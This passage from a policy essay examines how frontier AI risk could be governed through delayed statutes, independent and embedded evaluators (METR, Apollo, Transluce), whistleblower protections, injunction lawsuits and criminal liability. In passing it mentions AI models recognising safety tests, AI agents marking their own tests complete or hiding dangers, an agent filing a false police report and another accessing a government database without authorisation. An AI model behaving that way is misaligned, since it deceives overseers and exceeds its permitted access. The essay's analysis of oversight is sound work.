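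Delay may be the most serious objection in the near term, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, so it may matter more than the rest of the bill.

Even a law that starts on time can go out of date. California's threshold of 10^26 calculations is meant to identify the most dangerous models. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing, and SB 53 would not apply. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only legislators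 can adopt them. New York's office can write some rules itself. This is faster, but it also gives companies a permanent place to lobby, so a state that wants its rules to keep up with the technology has to accept more risk of regulatory capture.

These duties do little to constrain governments' own projects. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU's law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Nuclear licensing has the same gap, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power plants but not the Navy's reactors or nuclear weapons. A state that took over a frontier developer could therefore escape most of the duties described here.

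Only governments can close that gap, by binding themselves through their own legislatures or through treaties. Treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history.

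## Checking from outside whether the duty is kept

A company's safety duty is weak if only the company can see whether it is complying, just as the ban on germ weapons was weak without inspectors. In the earlier example, a fine of just over $9 billion was enough to make the firm run its tests if regulators caught half of all violations. If they caught only one in 25, the fine would have to exceed $112 billion, which is more than the firm owns.

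A regulator that relies on a frontier developer's own reports will probably miss a lot. The developer holds the test results, the records of how it uses its models internally and the emails in which someone objected. It can leave the worst of these out of a public report without writing anything false.

An outside examiner is a weaker check if the developer chooses the examiner, pays the bill and can hire someone else next year. Even honest examiners differ in strictness. If three examiners each had an independent 50% chance of objecting to a doubtful safety case, a developer that could consult all three before hiring the most lenient would face an objection only one time in eight.

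### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects examiners comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, many heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some readings.

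For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed such an audit, moved about half, chosen at random, to the new system for two years, and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so an auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

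The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings had falsely put pollution below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. Under the new system, such false readings were 80% less common, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

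About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report could bring those plants the most severe penalties.

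Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its new auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still attract business if they weren't assigned at random.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives applies fairly directly to AI. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. A government that requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a pool to which every developer contributes. Random assignment would protect less than it did in Gujarat, though, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

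Measurement is a much bigger problem. Anyone with the right equipment can test a second sample of waste water and compare the results, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will help cause human extinction. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

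A model may also do well on a safety test because it has learned to recognise the test. The plants in Gujarat could do something similar, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An engineer who turned up unannounced could find the controls switched off. An unannounced test is harder to arrange for a model that checks everything it reads for signs of a test.

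Some parts of an AI audit are still matters of fact, such as whether a developer ran the forty tests it had promised. A second examiner with the same access should reach the same answer on these. For the other parts, a regulator could at least test the examiners. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly have someone plant a fault in a model and see which examiners found it. This would measure how well they find faults that somebody has already thought of, which may not be the ones that matter most.

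Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they were thorough or lenient with the organisation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can also examine training and internal use. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike a bank, which can't make its supervisors leave, Anthropic hosts its evaluators voluntarily.

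Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still make them remove confidential information. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

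Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI as well, but the programme the company announced on November 16 offers much less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

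Transluce is unusually frank about the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI refuses. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a model can do harm inside a company long before release. Its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This is the best feature of the arrangement, provided the committee is willing to act.

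Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

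OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Delays matter more in AI than in most industries because the models change quickly. METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on July 15 on November 5, sixteen weeks later, even though no request for delay is publicly known.

### What METR found at Anthropic

That verdict came from one of two reports that METR published the same day. The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on eleven weeks inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

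METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

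In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly twofold than as less than twofold.

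METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the models it expected to build, not its current ones.

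METR could show that Anthropic's August statement left out an important doubt because it had read both versions. An outsider could not have done so, since the statement matched Anthropic's own central estimate. Access of this kind therefore exposes things that published reports leave out. METR was also willing to embarrass Anthropic, as it had been before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

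The redactions are more troubling because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra recommends much more openness than this.

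Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the secrecy also protects its commercial lead. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, most redactions had hidden nothing important to the conclusions. It would be worrying if evaluators could publish freely only when their evidence had little commercial value. One remedy would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could check METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to competitors.

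### How independent the evaluators are

By Gujarat's standards, the new arrangements solve the problem of payment but little else:

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Does the company pay? | No | No, but it supplies computing | No, but it supplies computing |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for 20% of readings | Not routinely | Not routinely |
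| Can the company redact findings? | No | Yes | It can request it |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

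Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November reports are some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. But METR agreed that the July models were low-risk, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic must stop work on a profitable model. The point about staffing is harder to answer, because two and a half people working for eleven weeks amounts to about half a year of one person's time, which is very little for a company that runs thousands of experiments. A law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei favours, would prevent a company from removing them, and it would do more if it also stopped the company from choosing them.

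### Staff who report danger

Employees can see far more than a visiting team, but OpenAI's rules make it hard for them to pass on what they know. NPR reports that if someone whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A frightened employee would therefore do better to go to the government. Apollo says, in terms quoted by Mowshowitz, that it can't publish information from its talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

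Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

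These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The head of safety in the case of the skipped test would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the copied result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Embedded evaluators are not employees, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect them. It also doesn't protect people who go to the press.

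Anthropic's staff gained another way to report dangers when its shares began trading. US law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. An employee could use this route if Anthropic misled investors about a danger, but not if it disclosed the danger properly and carried on.

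Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even where the law would let them speak, because few know which promises a court would enforce. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise.

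Share-based pay discourages warnings even without such an agreement. An employee who owns $5 million of the company's shares and reveals something that lowers the price by 10% loses $500,000, even if nobody retaliates. Whistleblower laws do not protect against this loss. Listing the company on a stock exchange makes it easier for staff to sell their shares and speak freely, but they may still be waiting to receive more shares.

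### Whether to leave

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to the danger then surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), by Digital Market Reports.

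Robinson's departure is the more informative of the two for anyone who relies on OpenAI's published reports, because few people were better placed to judge them. But the verdict "broken" came without evidence, so outsiders can't tell from it which safeguard failed or whether a regulator should intervene.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio went further and urged others to follow, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this. Skilled people help a company build more capable models even when they work on safety, and their presence helps reassure customers, recruits and legislators that the company is careful. Employees can also influence a company by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they got Altman reinstated.

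That threat worked because nearly everyone made it at once. If only the most worried 5% leave, the company can replace them with people who worry less, and there may be nobody left who is inclined to object to the next release. People who leave also sometimes start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed despite his high estimate of the danger. Someone in his position can do research that needs access to the most capable models and raise an alarm about things no outsider would see.

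Whether safety staff should stay or resign depends largely on whether they change what their company does. Someone who can delay a release, or whose findings have led to a delay before, probably does more good by staying. The case for leaving is stronger for people whose warnings the company ignores while it cites their work as proof of its caution. But staff must judge their own influence, with their salary and shares at stake. Anyone who has evidence of a specific danger would be wise to report it before resigning, while they can still see the records and SB 53 clearly protects them.

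## Court orders to stop and criminal punishment

An employee or evaluator who finds a danger can report it, but somebody else has to stop the work. Where no regulator can stop it, people have asked judges to. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks fines or jail. A judge can issue one before any harm occurs, so it could in principle prevent extinction.

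### The collider suits

Walter Wagner, a retired American radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, brought the 2008 suit in Hawaii because they feared the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, they sued CERN, the US Department of Energy and two other American science bodies. They had to allege a breach of US law, and chose the law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance.

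Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. She ruled that her court had no jurisdiction because the United States had paid for only about a tenth of the collider, too little to make it a major federal project. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) later filed a brief with the appeal court on behalf of a group of physicists, including two Nobel Prize winners, who supported the dismissal. The brief argued that withdrawing the American money would not stop the project.

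The Ninth Circuit rejected the case on another ground, lack of standing, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show a concrete injury, suffered or about to happen, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In a passage quoted by The Escapist, the judges wrote that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact". They added that the US government was only an observer at CERN, so its failure to write an environmental report could not have caused the destruction of the Earth.

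Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the substance in 2010, when a German citizen asked it to make her government oppose the collider experiments. The court held that, however large the alleged harm, she had to give a coherent account of how the collider would cause it, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough.

### Judging a tiny chance of total loss

If a court did hear such a case, Johnson warns, the usual test for an early injunction would begin to unravel. The American judge Richard Posner put one version of that test into a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the injunction if

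P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the plaintiff is right, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly agrees.

If a year's delay would cost the collider's owners $1 billion, and the judge values eight billion lives at $10 million each, the formula favours an injunction when the chance of disaster is more than about one in 80 million. No judge can tell a chance of one in 80 million from one in eight billion, and the chance that the judge has misunderstood the physics is much larger than either. The owners could also argue that the delay might postpone a discovery that would save humanity, and the formula would then give no useful answer.

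Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusions, even if the judges cannot follow the physics. They can ask whether the theory keeps changing, whether earlier safety reports contained mistakes and whether the reviewers had a stake in the answer. A judge could ask much the same about an AI developer's safety case. The answers would show how far to trust the developer's reassurance, but they would not produce a probability, and the judge would still have to decide how much doubt justifies stopping the work.

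In AI cases, the chance of catastrophe is not tiny by the developers' own estimates, and Amodei's is at least 10%. It is harder to decide who may sue and what a court should order.

### Governments and international bodies

CERN has immunity in its host countries, and governments generally can't be sued without their consent either. The United States has not consented to suits over harm that results from officials' policy judgements. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah held the government liable for failing to protect people who lived downwind of its nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeal court overturned the award in 1987 because the conduct of the tests was a matter of policy, and Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990.

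International organisations lost some protection in US courts in 2019, when the Supreme Court held that they have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The case concerned Indian villagers harmed by a coal plant that part of the World Bank had financed. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their claim was mainly about events in India. A lawsuit would be a poor way to stop a dangerous project run by a state.

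### Shell and a duty of care to the world

The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie did much better against the oil company Shell, at first. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell had to meet this target in its own operations and make a serious effort to meet it for its suppliers and customers, whose use of its fuel caused most of the emissions.

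No statute contained that figure. Dutch law requires people and companies to take the care that society can expect of them, even where no written rule applies. To decide what this meant for Shell, the judges used climate science, human rights treaties and the United Nations' principles for business, although neither the treaties nor the principles bind companies directly. Shell argued that it could not solve the problem alone, but the judges held that this did not excuse it from doing its part. They let Milieudefensie sue on behalf of people in the Netherlands, but not on behalf of the whole world's population.

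In November 2024 the appeal court in The Hague cancelled the order, though it agreed that Shell must limit its emissions because of the threat to human rights. It suggested that investing in new oil and gas fields might conflict with this duty. But it found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which any one oil company must cut its customers' emissions, and Shell already had plans to reduce its own. The court also thought an order about sales might achieve nothing, since Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which a competitor would then sell instead. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

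A court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2025. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, wanted the energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake. The court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable to a property owner in a distant country, but it dismissed his claim because the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years was only about 1%. The claim concerned only one man's property, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe for everyone would be much more serious.

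A Dutch court, at least, could find that an AI developer owes people a similar duty of care. The court would then have to decide how much testing the duty required, and experts agree even less about this than about what share of emissions cuts oil companies should make.

### Asking judges to stop AI developers

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked the court that had dismissed the collider case to bar OpenAI from the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claims for lack of standing, because Hunt had described harms that "could" or "may" happen and that would affect Hunt no more than other residents. Barring OpenAI would also have left similar companies free to operate in Hawaii.

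The requirement of a personal injury is poorly suited to existential risk, because extinction threatens everyone alike. Hunt could try again, and had filed an amended complaint by October 2025, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Federal judges apply the same rule to smaller complaints. Inside Class Actions describes a July 2026 ruling that Google's users could not sue over what its Gemini assistant might have learned from their messages unless they plausibly alleged what it had learned.

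Public Citizen and three other nonprofits chose a state court instead. On November 12, 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

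- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

California nonprofits are seeking two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop each company from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable systems.

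Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". It also cites Amodei's 25% estimate and Anthropic's statement to investors about the limits of insurance. The plaintiffs add recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

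A company whose chief executive has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe will find it awkward to call the danger speculative. But most such warnings are about AI in general, some are a decade old, and in none of them does an executive admit that a particular model is too dangerous to build. Using them in court may also discourage executives from speaking, which would deprive the public of useful warnings.

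### What stands in the plaintiffs' way

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a medical association's suit against an insurer. Federal courts have become stricter about such claims, so the nonprofits probably have a better chance in San Francisco than Hunt had in Honolulu.

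They must also show that the practices are illegal. Hacking is already illegal, but no statute forbids building superintelligence, so they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. California judges have interpreted nuisance broadly. In 2017 an appeal court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was harmful. But lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas most of the harm in this case lies in the future. In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not apply to "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

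Even a sympathetic judge might prefer a narrower order. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will find a freeze much harder to justify. He points out that a developer may be able to control a system without fully understanding it. For instance, a court could order the companies to keep test agents off the internet, which would address the hacking without stopping all new models.

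The proposed freeze would also be hard to apply. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, and nobody could say for certain whether it was more capable. The order would bind five groups of companies but not their Chinese rivals or a new American one. That objection defeated Hunt and helped to undo the order against Shell. But the order would give the five some protection from claims like those in the antitrust suit over their alleged agreement to slow down, because they would be obeying a judge.

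Cost is another obstacle if the nonprofits want the court to order a freeze before trial. California normally makes private plaintiffs who obtain such an order post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Delaying a frontier model by a few months could cost billions of dollars, far more than these groups could guarantee.

According to Bot Mutiny, the companies had filed no response by November 13. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, mentioned no ruling.

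State governments are better placed to bring these cases, because they usually do not have to prove a loss of their own or post a bond. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, though the request may not have been the cause, because OpenAI had other reasons to pause after the attack on Hugging Face. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

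### Convicting the company

A court can also punish a company for a danger it has already created. A criminal fine is no better than damages at deterring a harm larger than the company's assets, and fines are often far smaller than damages. In 2018 a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise, California. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the legal maximum. It had separately agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims of this and other fires.

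A conviction can also lead to a court-appointed monitor or the loss of government contracts, but prosecutors often settle with large companies to avoid such consequences. After the two 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive regulators, not with killing passengers. They agreed in 2021 to postpone the prosecution, and in 2025 to drop it in return for payments and safety spending of about $1.1 billion. A jury acquitted the only employee they put on trial, a former test pilot.

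Britain passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 partly because the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise had collapsed. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities were managed or organised caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, but prosecutors need not show that any one of them was personally guilty. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure, so the offence could cover habits like NASA's tolerance of damaged seals.

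The Act would also suit the case of the skipped virus test. If senior managers had let AI agents mark their own tests as complete and people died as a result, a jury could convict the developer without deciding what any employee or agent knew. But the Act applies only after someone has died, and only an organisation can be convicted under it. The first firm convicted, in 2011, was a small one whose geologist had died in a collapsed pit, and it was fined £385,000.

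Under an older British law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer commits a crime by exposing the public to risks that it could reasonably have prevented, even if nobody is hurt. London's Science Museum broke this law by poorly maintaining a cooling system that might have spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Its trustees appealed, arguing that nobody had shown that the bacteria had escaped. They lost in 1993 because the possibility of danger was enough. Under a similar law, a court could punish a developer for skipping the virus test even if nobody had yet misused the model.

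### Convicting the people in charge

The threat of prison can deter a director whose company could never pay for the harm. Normally, prosecutors must prove what the director knew or intended. *United States v. Park* (1975) is the leading exception. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rodents in its warehouses, and Park left the problem to subordinates, who did not fix it. He was convicted and fined a total of $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

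Courts have since used this rule to send people to prison, though seldom for long. Two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after its eggs gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010, although prosecutors had no evidence that either executive knew the eggs were contaminated.

The Park rule covers only certain laws, mainly on food and drugs, and the state AI laws impose civil fines rather than prison. If legislators extended the rule to AI, the people in charge could be convicted even though no employee knew about the skipped test. The chief executive and perhaps the head of safety would have to show that they could not have prevented it. They would therefore have a strong reason to distrust a report that all forty tests had passed.

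However, this would also punish people who had behaved reasonably, and careful people might refuse to lead safety teams. One compromise is British safety law, under which a director or manager shares the company's guilt only if they consented to the offence, knowingly tolerated it or allowed it through neglect. A head of safety who asked sensible questions would probably escape conviction, but a chief executive who gave the safety team three days to run a test that needed six might not.

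### A crime of postericide

In 2017, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a much graver offence, "postericide", in an article on endangering humanity as an international crime. Someone would commit it through intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction, or near extinction, of humanity, even if the conduct did not have that result. McKinnon argues that international criminal law exists to protect humanity from the worst wrongs, so it should also cover the danger of human extinction. She had mainly climate change in mind and suggested looking first at the people behind organised climate denial.

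Punishing risk without harm is the least problematic part of the proposal, since laws on drunk driving and workplace safety already do it. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because people are entitled to know in advance which acts could send them to prison. If conduct "fit to bring about" extinction meant conduct more likely than not to cause it, hardly any AI project would qualify. If a 1% chance were enough, all executives who accept the median expert estimate of AI risk might be suspects, though that estimate is for AI as a whole, not any one company's model. Climate change raises the same problem, because no single company's emissions could cause extinction.

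A reckless person knows about a risk and takes it without good reason. Requiring recklessness therefore also has the awkward effect of making executives who acknowledge the danger easier to convict than those who sincerely believe there is none. An executive who publicly puts the danger at 25% has already admitted knowing about the risk, but could still argue that taking it was justified because less careful rivals would otherwise build the technology. The court would then have to decide whether anyone should be building it, a policy question of the kind judges try to avoid.

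It is also unclear whom to charge. The International Criminal Court, the obvious place for such trials, can try people but not companies. A chief executive who approves a dangerous release is an easy choice, but the decision might instead belong to a board, a committee or a government that pressed for speed. Junior engineers contribute to the release but can't stop it. If AI agents hid the danger, perhaps no person was reckless. The court can hold civilian leaders responsible for crimes by people under their control, but its rules don't recognise crimes by software.

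Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, so the court would have trouble reaching most frontier developers even if its members adopted the new offence. National laws against particular acts would be easier to enforce. In the United States, developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime punishable by up to life in prison, and prosecutors do not have to estimate the chance of extinction. Legislators could also make it a crime to release a model after a regulator had refused permission, or to falsify a safety test. A defendant would know what these laws prohibited, but they would not convey how grave it is to endanger all of humanity, which is part of McKinnon's purpose.

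### What states owe under international law

International law may require governments to pass such laws. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The precautionary principle, which the paper considers a general principle of international law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious and irreversible harm. Human rights treaties also oblige states to protect life, including from threats that private companies create. The paper concludes that governments must regulate AI even though experts disagree about the danger.

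The International Court of Justice gave this kind of argument some support in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states must use appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. But the court could rely on a strong scientific consensus, which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge does not exist for extinction by AI. They also note that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. Even if the duty exists, it does not require a particular law, and the US government could say that the White House accord was enough to meet it.

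Enforcing the duty would be harder still. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan proceeded, because the other states had not consented to the court's jurisdiction in these cases. In 2016 the court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president decided it with a casting vote.

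Companies mostly have no duties of their own under international law, because it is states that make treaties and promise to control what happens under their authority. National courts occasionally make exceptions. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers sue a Canadian mining company for alleged forced labour in breach of international law. In 2018, by contrast, the US Supreme Court barred foreigners from suing foreign companies under the main American statute for such claims.

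States can reach companies indirectly by agreeing to pass similar national laws. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council required every country to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council could order countries to control dangerous AI development in the same way, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto such a resolution.
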